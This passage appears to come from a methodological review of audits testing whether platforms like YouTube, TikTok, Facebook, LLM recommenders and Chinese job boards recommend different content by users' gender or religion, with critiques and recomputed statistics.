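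The study's abstract gives no result for gender, and Xue and colleagues don't explain in their description how the profiles signalled it. This matters because a gendered name, a gender field and a list of "girls' videos" would test different things. The experiment is therefore not yet evidence for or against an effect of stated gender, but it could become evidence because the dataset is public. If the 396 profiles were split evenly, there would be 198 of each gender, far more than in either YouTube audit. An analyst would need to know each profile's assigned gender and check that the female and male profiles followed the same script.

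The age results suggest that behaviour can quickly outweigh the details given on an account. If a platform responds to childlike viewing after one session, a user who changes their gender field but keeps the same habits may notice little change in their feed.

### Copying an account's history

The most direct test of the gender field on an established account would be to copy the account, change the gender on one copy and compare the feeds. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, developed a way to make such copies on TikTok. They ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones and intercepted its traffic. They then sent TikTok the same traffic from new accounts, which gave each one the original's record of watched and skipped videos. They report that TikTok's algorithm treated the copies indistinguishably.

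The researchers used the method to study users' control over their feeds. An account first watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. Some copies of the account then skipped videos on that topic, while others marked them "Not Interested". Both actions reduced the topic's share of the feed, and the button usually reduced it more. When copies started watching the topic again, many of their feeds filled up with it, especially for cooking and fitness. They repeated the experiment five times for each topic.

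Kaplan and colleagues didn't vary gender. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) lists gender among the account details that can affect a feed, but tests only actions such as liking and skipping. The copying method would suit a gender test well because it removes the main weakness of new accounts while keeping histories the same.

An auditor could build a history on one account, copy it to 40 others, and randomly give 20 of them a typically female nickname and 20 a typically male one. TikTok lets new users choose a nickname, a step Kaplan and colleagues skipped. The auditor should compare the copies with each other and not with the original, because the published method copies activity in the For You feed but not the videos the original account found through search. The auditor would need many copies because identical TikTok accounts can receive quite different videos.

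The auditor should also repeat the test with several histories, because the X experiment suggests a name may matter only for some kinds of user.

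## Using viewing habits to stand for gender

Other researchers vary what an account watches instead of its stated gender. They look up which videos are popular with women and which with men, use a program to play one kind or the other on each account, and label the account female or male accordingly.

If the accounts are otherwise identical, this design measures the effect of group-typical behaviour. It can show that someone with viewing habits common among women gets a different feed from someone with habits common among men, but not that the platform responds to gender, because only the viewing differs. The difference could come from collaborative filtering or from the platform guessing gender from the viewing, and an outsider could not tell which from the feeds.

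### Cars and gaming against style and blogs

Tan and colleagues used this design on YouTube with 160 accounts. The 80 male-coded accounts watched videos in the Autos & Vehicles, Sports, and Gaming categories. The 80 female-coded accounts watched videos in Howto & Style and People & Blogs. The researchers created all the accounts at the same time and ran them in the same environment under the same rules.

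Each account began with ten preselected videos, eight from its gendered categories and two from News & Politics. The program watched at least 80% of each video, up to 45 minutes. At each of the next 150 steps, it recorded what YouTube recommended and chose what to watch next. It was set to make 80% of its clicks in the gendered categories and 20% in News & Politics. The gaps between clicks were mostly short and occasionally long, to imitate human browsing.

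Fixing the share of news clicks strengthens the design because it rules out more frequent news clicks as the reason one group received more political videos. But the accounts chose from whatever YouTube offered them, so they could click on different news stories and build up different political viewing histories.

The paper does not report whether all the accounts in a group started with the same ten videos. If they did, some of the difference between the groups could come from those videos, and adding accounts would not remove that effect. An auditor can avoid this by drawing a new set of starting videos for each account.

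### More political videos for the female-coded accounts

The experiment produced 509,336 recommendations, about 21 per step, and 78,728 of them were political. Tan and colleagues based their main comparison on the last 50 steps, when they expected the recommendations to have settled. Political videos made up 17.2% of recommendations to female-coded accounts and 13.4% of those to male-coded accounts (p = 0.009).

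The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 6.6 points for this 3.8-point difference. The test compares two groups of 80 accounts, so it doesn't treat thousands of related recommendations as independent. The last 30, 40, 60 and 70 steps gave almost the same result, but these windows overlap too much to count as separate confirmations.

The political share of accounts' feeds varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points for the female-coded accounts and 7.8 for the male-coded ones. If the shares roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen female-coded account would have a more political feed than a randomly chosen male-coded one about 62% of the time.

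Videos from their own gendered categories made up 53.0% of the male-coded accounts' feeds and 48.1% of the female-coded accounts' feeds. Videos that were neither political nor from those categories made up about a third of both, so the extra political videos in the female-coded feeds mostly replaced videos about those accounts' main interests. Tan and colleagues conclude that YouTube kept male-coded accounts closer to their existing interests. But the male-coded accounts had three interest categories and the female-coded accounts had two, and three categories will usually include more of what YouTube recommends to everyone. Accounts that watched only news would show how often each category appears without any gendered viewing.

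The number of categories also affects the paper's measure of diversity, Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of recommendations in category i, and H rises when a feed covers more categories or covers them more evenly. Male-coded accounts scored 2.79 and female-coded accounts 2.68, a significant difference. However, the male-coded interests spanned three categories and the female-coded interests only two. If the interest videos were split evenly among these categories, they would add 0.53 × log₂3 ≈ 0.84 to the male-coded score and 0.48 × log₂2 = 0.48 to the female-coded score. The design could therefore raise the male-coded score by up to 0.36 relative to the female-coded score, more than three times the observed gap. When the researchers merged the interest categories into one, the female-coded accounts had the more diverse feeds, scoring 1.40 against 1.32.

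### Issues and ideology

Tan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, to sort the political videos into 21 issues. People labelled a random 10% of the videos, and the model's issue labels matched theirs in 89.4% of cases. The table lists the eight issues with a significant difference and gives each issue's average share of an account's political recommendations. The last column shows the t-tests recalculated from the published averages and standard deviations, with 80 accounts in each group.

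| Issue | Male-coded | Female-coded | Published p-value | Recomputed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and crime | 17.8% | 9.4% | 0.000005 | 0.000003 |
| Defence | 24.5% | 17.3% | 0.043 | 0.006 |
| Transportation | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| International affairs | 11.4% | 15.1% | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| Culture and arts | 4.9% | 8.1% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Space, science and technology | 3.0% | 4.7% | 0.023 | 0.011 |
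| Environment | 1.0% | 2.9% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Agriculture | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The other 13 issues showed no significant difference in the paper. They include immigration, health, education, human rights and macroeconomics.

Some of the published p-values do not match the averages beside them, and this changes which topics remain significant after correcting for 21 comparisons. Law and crime, culture and arts, environment, and agriculture pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction with either the published or the recomputed p-values. The paper highlights both defence, which passes only with the recomputed value, and international affairs, which passes only with the published one.

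These percentages also don't account for how political each feed was, so multiplying them by the political share gives a rough figure for the whole feed. Defence videos made up about 3.3% of recommendations to male-coded accounts (0.245 × 13.4) and 3.0% of those to female-coded accounts (0.173 × 17.2), which is almost the same. For law and crime, the figures are about 2.4% and 1.6%, so that difference remains but is smaller than in the table.

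The ideology of recommended videos differed less clearly between the accounts. The same model classified videos as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, mainly from their titles, and treated titles with no ideological content as neutral. Neutral videos made up 70.9% of political recommendations to female-coded accounts and 63.3% of those to male-coded accounts (p = 0.02). Right-leaning videos made up 12.5% and 11.5% respectively, with no significant difference (p = 0.50). Male-coded accounts received more left-leaning videos, 22.9% against 18.0%, but this difference was also not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

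Tan and colleagues conclude that male-coded accounts received more polarised content. Their evidence is the difference in neutral videos, since neither kind of partisan video differed significantly on its own. If every video has one of the three labels, the shares should add up to 100%, but they add up to 101.4% for the female-coded accounts and 97.7% for the male-coded ones. The 7.6-point difference in neutral videos therefore needs checking against the original data.

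The researchers also compared how much the accounts' political videos overlapped. They linked two accounts if YouTube had recommended more than 20 of the same political videos to both. This linked 29% of possible pairs among the male-coded accounts in the network and 20% among the female-coded ones (p = 0.003). Two measures of how strongly the accounts formed clusters did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.076 and 0.635).

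Within a cluster, some accounts' clicks predicted what other accounts were shown next. Tan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the clusters shape later recommendations. But they defined the clusters by shared recommendations, so some of this relationship follows from that definition.

### Whether the result is gender bias

Tan and colleagues state that "male" and "female" refer to behavioural signals, not anyone's identity. Yet they attribute the differences to gender bias in their title and conclusions, and write that YouTube "steered" male-coded users towards certain issues.

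Every number in the paper would remain correct if the groups of accounts were called "cars, sport and gaming" and "style and blogs" instead of being named by gender. Some of the differences in political issues look like ordinary effects of the topics the accounts watched. The accounts that watched car videos received more political videos about transportation, and those that watched style videos received more about culture and arts. YouTube could produce both results without any information about gender.

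The experiment also combines several habits. Gaming alone might account for the lower political share, or People & Blogs might contain videos that are unusually close to politics. Separate accounts for each category would show which habit affects the political share. If gaming reduced political content but sport did not, "male" would be a poor description of the cause, since both are supposed to be typical male viewing.

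A comparison unrelated to gender would also be useful. An auditor could run the same experiment with two categories that women and men watch about equally, perhaps travel and pets. If the political share of those feeds also differed by about 4 points, the original gap would be no larger than the gap between two interests unrelated to gender. The simulation in the same paper cannot replace this test because it assumes a preference for users of the same gender.

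"Gender bias" could also mean that women and men end up with different feeds, whatever the cause. The size of that difference depends on how common these habits are in each group. If 60% of women and 40% of men had the female-coded habits, and everyone else had the male-coded ones, women's feeds would be only 0.2 × 3.8 ≈ 0.8 points more political than men's. Real viewers also mix these categories, and few are likely to follow an 80/20 rule.

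The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that, on YouTube, two sets of viewing habits led to somewhat different amounts of political content and to different political issues, even though the accounts clicked on news equally often.

### Teenagers' accounts on TikTok

Several organisations have tested what TikTok recommends to fictional teenagers. The charity Plan International UK used girls' and boys' accounts, according to Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’*. In Denmark, the Center for Digital Pædagogik and the analysis firm Analyse & Tal studied misogynistic content shown to young men, according to B.T.'s *Unge mænd møder kvindefjendsk indhold efter få minutters scrolling* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Harm, formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate, summarises its investigation *The Looks Trap* on its campaign page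 *Protect Kids from Online Harm*.

| Test | Accounts | Interests | Comparison by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan International UK | 6, aged 13 to 16 | Music, dance and drama for one girl's account | Girls and boys |
| Danish study | 8 men, aged 16 to 19 | Fitness, dating, investing and gaming | None reported |
| *The Looks Trap* | 6 boys, aged 13 | Fitness and appearance, then more harmful content | None |

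Plan International UK said the feeds became "clearly gendered within the first 20 minutes of use". The girls' accounts received videos promoting unrealistic beauty standards and luxury lifestyles. The boys' accounts received videos that glorified wealth, physical strength and emotional isolation, along with misogynistic messages. After the charity built one 13-year-old girl's account around music, dance and drama, the feed moved to sadness and mental health, and then to suicide, self-harm and substance abuse.

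This test has the comparison that the other two lack, but six accounts are too few to measure a difference between girls and boys. Hits Radio also describes the interests for only one account, and if the charity gave the girls and boys different interests, the feeds could differ for that reason alone. To show that TikTok treated the accounts differently because of gender, the charity would need a boy's account with the same interest in music, dance and drama.

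Plan International UK also surveyed 1,440 children aged 7 to 17. Among girls, 70% said they regularly saw online messages about how they should look, behave or dress, or what careers and interests they should pursue, compared with 67% of boys. If about half the sample were girls, this 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. Girls and boys may still have seen very different messages, because the question covered everything from appearance to careers.

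The charity reported harmful videos to TikTok during the test, and TikTok decided they did not break its rules. Hits Radio wrote that it had contacted TikTok for comment, but it did not include a reply.

The Danish researchers searched for and interacted with videos about each young man's interests, then let the accounts scroll automatically for an hour. They were watching for "manosphere" content, which demeans women or promotes limits on their freedom. It appeared after three minutes on average, and after 21 seconds in one case. The researchers had not searched for misogyny, so the test supports the claim that young men with fairly ordinary interests can encounter it without looking for it.

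B.T. mentions no female accounts in the study. A young woman interested in dating and fitness might receive the same videos, or different ones that are just as hostile to women. How quickly the content first appears is also a poor measure of how common it is, since one early video and a feed full of them can give the same result.

The researchers also analysed a year of TikTok viewing history from each of 29 men aged 15 to 22. They identified an average of five or six manosphere videos per man each week. They call this a minimum because they could not identify every relevant video, and they warn that the 29 men are not a representative sample. At a hypothetical 100 videos a day, the identified videos would make up a little under 1% of each man's viewing. Collecting the same data from young women would provide the missing comparison between real male and female users. TikTok had not replied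 to the Danish news agency Ritzau by its deadline.

### How The Looks Trap produced its figures

*The Looks Trap* is about "looksmaxxing", a trend in which young men try to maximise their attractiveness, sometimes with dangerous drugs, extreme diets or deliberate injuries to the face. Faisal (2026) reports in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos...* that researchers ran six accounts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland for two hours and analysed 6,781 recommended posts.

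According to Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026), the accounts paused on and liked four kinds of video: harmless workouts and supplements, general looksmaxxing, promotion of harmful practices such as starvation diets, and content about suicide and self-harm. The accounts therefore imitated boys whose anxiety about their bodies was getting worse, not just boys interested in fitness.

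One account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes, and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. By the second hour, the researchers judged that one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules. Antipov (2026) reports in *Опасный ролик каждые 29 секунд. Комплексы 13-летних оказались отличным товаром* that recommendations of suicide and self-harm content were 19 times as common as in the first hour, and recommendations of dangerous looksmaxxing practices were three times as common.

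According to the Center for Countering Digital Harm, the 19-fold increase came after its researchers simulated worsening anxiety. Liking suicide videos presumably caused some of the increase, so it does not show how far TikTok would have moved the accounts by itself. A second set of accounts that liked only fitness videos for both hours would show how much of the increase would have happened anyway. The average may also hide large differences between accounts, since Faisal reports that three of the six ended up in a "rabbit hole" of such content.

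The accounts also scrolled quickly. Six accounts, each running for two hours, went through 6,781 posts in total, or about one every six seconds. That pace helps explain the headline finding of a rule-breaking post every 29 seconds. If one in four posts broke the rules and a boy watched each post for 20 seconds, he would see a rule-breaking one every 80 seconds.

TikTok objected that real teenagers do not typically use the app this way and that six simulated accounts cannot represent them all. Antipov adds that TikTok specifically criticised the deliberate interaction with certain kinds of post. TikTok also pointed to the safety features on teenagers' accounts and the keyword filters for parents. The criticisms of the test are good reasons not to use it to estimate an average boy's exposure, but they are a weaker defence of what TikTok showed these accounts, because a boy already anxious about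 his body might well pause on such videos.

*The Looks Trap* used only boys' accounts, so it can show what TikTok may recommend to a boy who behaves this way, but not whether a girl would receive less of the same content. It is also unclear whether TikTok registered the accounts as male. Pixel Magazine says they were registered to 13-year-olds and that the researchers imitated boys through what they watched and liked.

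### Crossing stated gender with viewing habits

To separate gender from habits, an auditor needs accounts with every combination of the two. On YouTube, that means accounts set to female and to male, with half of each group given viewing habits typical of women and half given habits typical of men. The auditor should assign both the gender setting and the habits at random, and use unisex names so that only the setting signals gender. A regression can then estimate the effects:

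Y = β₀ + β₁ × female setting + β₂ × female-typical habits + β₃ × (female setting × female-typical habits) + error

Y is the outcome, such as the political share of an account's feed. Each of the two variables is 1 when its description applies and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the effect of the female setting on accounts with male-typical habits, and β₁ + β₃ is its effect on accounts with female-typical habits. β₂ is the effect of female-typical habits when the setting is male. If only β₂ differs from zero, the feed responds to viewing habits but not to the stated gender. If β₃ differs from zero, the effect of the gender setting depends on the viewing history.

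Tan and colleagues could have included the gender setting without creating more accounts. With 40 accounts for each combination of habits and setting, they could still compare 80 accounts with 80 on either one. Given the variation they observed, either comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 4 points. Detecting a 2-point effect of the setting would take about 640 accounts. Estimating β₃ as precisely as the average effect of the setting would take four times as many accounts.

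The auditor should take the habits from many viewing histories donated by women and men, so that the result doesn't depend on one person's taste. The auditor should also include histories that are common among both women and men, because many users have them. The accounts should then all choose videos by the same rule, as in the experiment on X. As with the names on X, finding no effect from the gender setting would not rule out that the platform uses a gender it has inferred.

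The same approach would work for *The Looks Trap*. Researchers could run its script on accounts with girls' names and accounts with boys' names, then do the same with a second script based on videos that girls who worry about their appearance actually watch. If girls' and boys' accounts received equally harmful feeds under each script, but the feeds differed between scripts, the difference would come from the viewing. If girls' and boys' accounts received different feeds under the same script, the name would have affected what TikTok recommended.

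## Other evidence on religious identity

Researchers have tested religion far less often than gender. The Arabic YouTube audit found no consistent difference between Sunni and Shia accounts. Nobody appears to have published an audit in 2025 or 2026 that compares Muslim, Hindu, Christian or Jewish accounts on a large platform.

Recent audits have varied characteristics other than religion. *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports 323 experiments with accounts that leaned towards different parties, and *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares countries and age groups. The most closely related YouTube audit is *Empire Amplifier* (2026), which used automated browsers in Kyrgyzstan with Kyrgyz as their preferred language. Language can be a weak proxy for religion,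 since speakers of the same language may have different religions or none.

The gap may exist partly because an auditor can change a gender field in seconds, but usually has to build a religious identity from viewing habits and then justify choosing those habits.

### Religious videos for accounts that showed no interest

In 2024, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) ran four investigations of YouTube, each with two accounts. In two of them, the accounts watched identical content and differed only in their listed gender or age. In the other two, the accounts watched partly different content. The researchers built each account's viewing history over five days, averaging 19 minutes a day, then recorded its homepage every six hours for a month.

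None of the eight accounts had watched religious videos or shown any other interest in religion. YouTube recommended religious videos to all of them anyway, including sermons and livestreamed services, and almost all of these videos were Christian. The table counts only videos recommended to one account in a pair but not the other, and the percentages are shares of those videos.

| Main interest | First account | Second account |
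|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Male: 8 (2.6%) | Female: 3 (1%) |
| Male lifestyle gurus | Aged 13: 5 (2%) | Aged 30: 1 (0.3%) |
| "Mommy vloggers" | Right-leaning news: 14 (5.5%) | Left-leaning news: 14 (3.9%) |
| Spanish-language news | Fringe conspiracy content: 14 (3.6%) | Mainstream lifestyle channel: 34 (7.2%) |

The male gaming account received 8 religious videos and the female one received 3, but these numbers are small. If each of the 11 videos had been equally likely to go to either account, a split at least this uneven would happen about 23% of the time.

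The accounts interested in mothers' video blogs and Spanish-language news received the most sermons. ISD suggests that people with these interests may tend to be more interested in religion. Collaborative filtering could then explain why these accounts received more sermons than the others.

In *Mommy Vlogger Personas* (Bhatnagar, 2024), the left-leaning and right-leaning "mommy vlogger" accounts received the same number of religious videos but different kinds. The left-leaning account's videos included ones about racial justice in the church and what the Bible says about cremation, while many of the right-leaning account's were livestreamed sermons or songs. The accounts' histories differed only in a 21-minute news session, which was MSNBC for one and Fox News for the other. That session may explain the contrast, but it could also be ordinary variation, because more than half of the videos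 differed even between accounts that had watched identical content.

### Content for everyone and content by identity

A platform can recommend a lot of religious content without treating religious groups differently. If Christian videos made up 4% of every YouTube user's homepage, Christian and Muslim users would see the same share. A Muslim or Jewish user might still object to the sermons, but the objection would be to what YouTube shows everyone by default.

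Suppose that accounts with typically Christian viewing habits get 10% Christian videos and accounts with typically Muslim habits get 1%. The effect of group-typical behaviour is the 9-point difference. If accounts with no religious viewing get 4%, Christian habits add 6 points and Muslim habits remove 3. Without this baseline, an auditor might attribute the whole 10% to the Christian accounts' viewing histories.

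The ISD accounts are a first attempt at such a baseline, but the table leaves out any video that both accounts in a pair received, so a sermon that YouTube showed to everyone would not appear in it. An auditor who wants a baseline should count every recommendation.

The investigations also do not establish why the videos were Christian. Bhatnagar's accounts imitated women in Delaware, where Christian videos may be popular. YouTube may also have been testing for new interests, which is ISD's explanation for why about half of the videos unique to one account were unrelated to its known interests. Running the same accounts from a mostly Muslim or mostly Hindu country would show whether the religion of the videos depends on what is popular locally.

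### Single accounts on Facebook

Two studies of nationalist content on Facebook each relied on one account. *If you like Hindutva…you might also like…* (Sundaram, 2024) examined the groups and pages that Facebook suggested to its author, a scholar of Hindu studies. Hindutva is a Hindu nationalist ideology. Sundaram argues that Facebook's suggestions reinforce Hindutva's casteism, or prejudice based on hereditary social rank, by connecting Hindu nationalist groups with caste-based communities.

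Sundaram had already joined or followed more than twenty groups and pages while researching Hindu nationalism. Facebook might suggest similar groups to anyone with that history, whatever their religion or caste. Sundaram thinks the suggestions may also reflect subtle markers of caste in the profile. To test this, a researcher could create several accounts that join the same groups and vary only the caste markers. Sundaram considered a quantitative study but chose to read a few groups more closely.

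On 4 February 2019, a Facebook researcher created a new account in India as a test and spent three weeks following every recommendation to join groups, watch videos and explore pages, according to The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech*. The feed filled with hate speech, misinformation and celebrations of violence. A Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2021) describes photographs of beheadings and doctored images of Indian air strikes on Pakistan in the feed.

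The test became public in 2021 among documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen released. Saaliq and Pathi (2021) reported in *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India*, an Associated Press article based on leaked documents, that the company had been selective in curbing hate speech and misinformation, particularly anti-Muslim content. This is evidence about moderation, and the test account cannot show whether Facebook recommended such content more to Hindus than to Muslims, because there was no second account for comparison.

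Reports disagree on the account's location. The New York Times places the user in Kerala, while WebJosh's *Facebook Led Test User In India To Gore, Fake News*, a copy of the Bloomberg story, describes a 21-year-old woman from Hyderabad living in Jaipur. Ten days into the test, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian security personnel in Kashmir, and India and Pakistan came close to war, so the same account might have received a less violent feed in another month. In BusinessWorld's *In just 21 days, Facebook led new user to gore, fake news*, Facebook responded that "one hypothetical test account" had inspired deeper and more rigorous analysis.

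In a test with a single account, Facebook's recommendations led a new user to violent nationalist content. This shows that it can happen, but is much weaker evidence of how often it does. If only 5% of accounts run in the same way ended up with such a feed, a single test would still find one 5% of the time. One positive result therefore rules out only rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten positive results from ten independent accounts would rule out rates below about 74%, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

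### Stating a religion in the request

People can also state their religion when they ask a chatbot for recommendations. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of how this affects the answers. The researchers asked ChatGPT for 20 songs as a fan of a singer, then repeated the request as, for example, a Muslim fan of the same singer. They did this for 500 singers, and for 500 directors with film titles instead of songs. They used settings that minimise random variation in ChatGPT's answers.

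One of their measures of overlap was Jaccard similarity, the number of titles in both lists divided by the number of different titles in the two lists together:

J = shared titles / (titles in list 1 + titles in list 2 − shared titles)

If two lists of 20 songs share 15, then J = 15 / (20 + 20 − 15) = 0.6. J is lower than the share of songs that stayed the same (75%) because each replacement adds a title to the total.

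The researchers calculated the average overlap with the neutral list for each religion and each gender term. The table gives the lowest and highest of these averages.

| Request | Religion stated | Gender stated |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Films | 0.34 to 0.41 | 0.46 to 0.55 |

Stating a religion left roughly 16 or 17 of the 20 recommended songs unchanged, but only 10 to 12 of the films. Stating a gender changed fewer songs and fewer films.

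Zhang and colleagues measured unfairness by how much the overlap varied between groups, for example by the gap between the highest and lowest averages. A change in the list was not unfair by itself, because the gap would be zero if every religion replaced exactly half of the list. For films, recommendations were less fair by gender (a gap of 0.09) than by religion (0.07), even though stating a religion changed more titles.

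The method also does not compare the Muslim list with the Christian list. If each shares 10 of 20 films with the neutral list, the two could be identical or have nothing in common. An auditor studying the effect of religion should compare them directly. The auditor should also test an irrelevant description, such as "left-handed", because any extra word might change some of the recommended films.

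### Newer language models

*FairEval* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct successor that includes religion. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now old models, with lists of 25 titles. Stating a religion again usually changed more titles than stating a gender. For GPT-4o, the similarity scores for films were 0.16 to 0.27 with a stated religion and 0.46 to 0.51 with a stated gender. This means that about 7 to 11 of the 25 films stayed on the list when a religion was stated, and 16 or 17 when a gender was stated.

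These figures need checking against the original lists. On a measure that depends on the order of titles, the paper's highest and lowest Gemini scores for films match Zhang and colleagues' 2023 ChatGPT scores for songs to four decimal places, for all eight attributes. Two models asked for different things would not match this closely by chance. The GPT-4o results for films also give a standard deviation of 0.0188 between gender groups on the same measure, which is impossible because a standard deviation cannot exceed half the range, here 0.0289 / 2 ≈ 0.0145.

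*Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, repeats the Gemini results and does not resolve the problem. It lists four religious identities (Buddhist, Christian, Hindu and Muslim), so the test has no Jewish or explicitly non-religious user.

Two studies from 2026 have stronger designs but left out religion. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Qwen3-8B on real film and music histories. They kept each history fixed and added one sentence stating the user's recorded gender, age or both. For comparison, they reworded the original request in three ways without adding identity information.

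Stating an identity changed the lists more, on average, than rewording the request did. The lists also moved towards items especially popular in the stated group, for all three models and both datasets. This is good evidence that demographic statements can still affect recommendations from recent models. But the average combines gender and age, so it does not show how much gender contributed.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, tested six families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave each model the same history of books, films or games twice, changing only the user's stated identity, for example from "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man". They scored the difference between the two recommendation lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), giving more weight to titles near the top. Most scores across gender, age and race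 were between 0.40 and 0.98. Race usually changed the lists most, but gender also changed them substantially.

The score does not subtract the effect of ordinary rewording. Suppose changing the gender gives a score of 0.50 and a harmless rewording gives 0.40. Most of the 0.50 could then come from the model's sensitivity to wording. A large score also does not show that either list is worse.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much changing a user's identity altered the models' internal representations. The correlation between this internal change and the change in the recommendation list rarely exceeded 0.22, so the internal change alone is a poor predictor of which users would get different recommendations.

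In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) collected 432 answers from the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok giving advice on buying shares, a house or life insurance. They gave the adviser and the client each a Christian, Muslim, Hindu or non-religious identity. The researchers classed only 12% to 18% of answers as free of religious bias, and non-religious clients often received advice framed by the adviser's faith.

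The researchers studied the wording of the advice, not whether the models recommended different investments. Most of their prompts mentioned a religion, so religious language in the answers is not surprising, and some clients might welcome it. The answers to non-religious clients are more troubling because the models applied someone else's religion to those clients. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) found that twenty models responded unevenly to people considering converting from one religion to another. Neither study tested recommendations of films, songs or posts.

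### Whether the prompts resemble real use

Few people tell a chatbot that they are a Hindu fan of a film director. Someone who does may want the recommendations to reflect their religion, so a changed list could be a correct response. Requests that mention only one artist also give religion unusual weight, because the model has much less to work with than it would with a history of a hundred films. A gender field may matter more on a new account for the same reason.

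Pronouns are a more natural cue for gender, but English has no equivalent for religion. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026), researchers gave language models a browsing history and asked for news suitable for "this user", then replaced "this user" with "him", "her" or "them".

In a working recommender, the company usually writes the prompt. YouTube's example prompt, which gives a viewer's age and gender, is closer to the tests by Gan and Dong and by Lu and colleagues than to a fan's request. A stated religion would be less realistic in such a prompt, because the platform has no field to copy it from. It would be more realistic in a chatbot that remembers a user mentioning Ramadan or a church choir in an earlier conversation.

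To test that situation, researchers could put the remark in the chatbot's saved notes, pair each religion with the same viewing history, and ask for films without mentioning religion again. Remarks about an equally time-consuming secular hobby would serve as the control. If the lists changed more with the religious remarks than with the secular ones, the model would be using religion without being asked to.

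## Job recommendations and job advertisements

People rarely apply for vacancies they never see, so a platform that shows women and men different jobs can affect their careers and pay. Researchers have made more progress in explaining such differences for jobs than for videos or news. Job seekers state their occupation, education and experience, so an auditor can build two realistic profiles that differ only in gender. Vacancies list a salary and requirements, which the auditor can compare.

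### Identical applicants on four Chinese job boards

In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) audited China's four largest job boards, which together have over 100 million monthly active job seekers. They created 2,240 fictitious profiles in pairs. Each pair shared the same qualifications, experience, current pay, city and desired job, and differed only in the gender field and a name to match it.

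The pairs covered 35 types of job, from administrative assistant to sales director, in four large cities. For each job and city, the researchers made one pair of profiles for people in their mid-twenties and another for people about ten years older. That made four profiles per job and city, or 560 on each board. All four boards require users to choose male or female, so no profile could leave gender blank for comparison.

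Both profiles in a pair logged in at the same moment and went through the same steps:

1. At the first login, the researchers published the profiles and immediately saved up to 100 recommended jobs for each.
2. Two weeks later, they saved each profile's top ten recommendations, applied to all ten, refreshed the page and saved the new top ten.
3. They repeated the second step twice more, at two-week intervals.
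4. After another two weeks, they logged in to count how often recruiters had viewed each profile.

Each profile applied for 30 jobs, for a total of about 67,000 applications across the experiment. The researchers analysed 177,320 recommendations, covering 81,231 different job advertisements.

Female and male profiles alike applied to whatever jobs the boards listed at the top. In terms of the earlier formula for Δ, the first login measures the effect of stated gender before the profile has any history, and later logins measure the effect with feedback included.

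Zhang and Kuhn believe theirs is the first outside audit of how job boards deliver vacancies. *'Wie zoekt, zal vinden'*, a study by Utrecht Data School, examined four large Dutch job sites in December 2020, using twelve profiles per site that varied in gender, ethnicity and age. However, it tested search results, not recommendations.

### Small gaps in pay, larger ones in wording

Out of every 100 jobs that the boards recommended to one profile in a pair, 87.6 also appeared in the other profile's list. The remaining 12.4 were unique to that profile. Shared jobs cannot create a gap, so

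gap across all recommendations = share of unique jobs × gap among unique jobs

Among the unique jobs, those recommended to men paid 1.54% more. Across all recommendations, the gap was therefore about 0.2% (0.124 × 1.54%), or just under 400 yuan a year on an average advertised salary of about 206,000 yuan.

| Characteristic | Gap among unique jobs | Gap across all recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Men 1.54% higher | 0.2% |
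| Experience requested | Men 7.19% higher (0.17 years) | 0.9% |
| Employer has 1,000 or more workers | Men 2.67 points more likely | 0.33 points |
| Stereotypically female wording | Women 0.576 standard deviations higher | 0.072 |
| Stereotypically male wording | Men 0.132 standard deviations higher | 0.016 |

The gap in required education was not significant.

To measure wording, the researchers reduced the advertisements to 172 common words and short phrases. They then tested whether each one appeared more often in the jobs unique to women or to men. After strict corrections for making 172 comparisons, 36 were significantly more common in the women's jobs and 22 in the men's. These are some of them:

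| Subject | More common in jobs only women saw | More common in jobs only men saw |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Listening, writing, administrative tasks | Leadership, planning, decision-making |
| Benefits | Maternity leave, parental leave, medical insurance | Commission, stock, free meals |
| Hours | Eight-hour days, flexible schedules | Overtime, night work, long travel |
| Personal qualities | Patient, careful, punctual | Entrepreneurial, able to work under pressure |

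Words about a candidate's face and figure also appeared more often in the jobs only women saw.

Zhang and Kuhn used four outside sources to judge which words are stereotypes, because someone who has already seen a list like this could easily decide that every word in it is one. The sources were word lists from published research, a survey on the American platform MTurk, a survey on a Chinese platform, and answers from ChatGPT. Each word received a score from 0 to 4 based on how many sources linked it to women, and a similar score for men. An advertisement's score is the sum of its words' scores.

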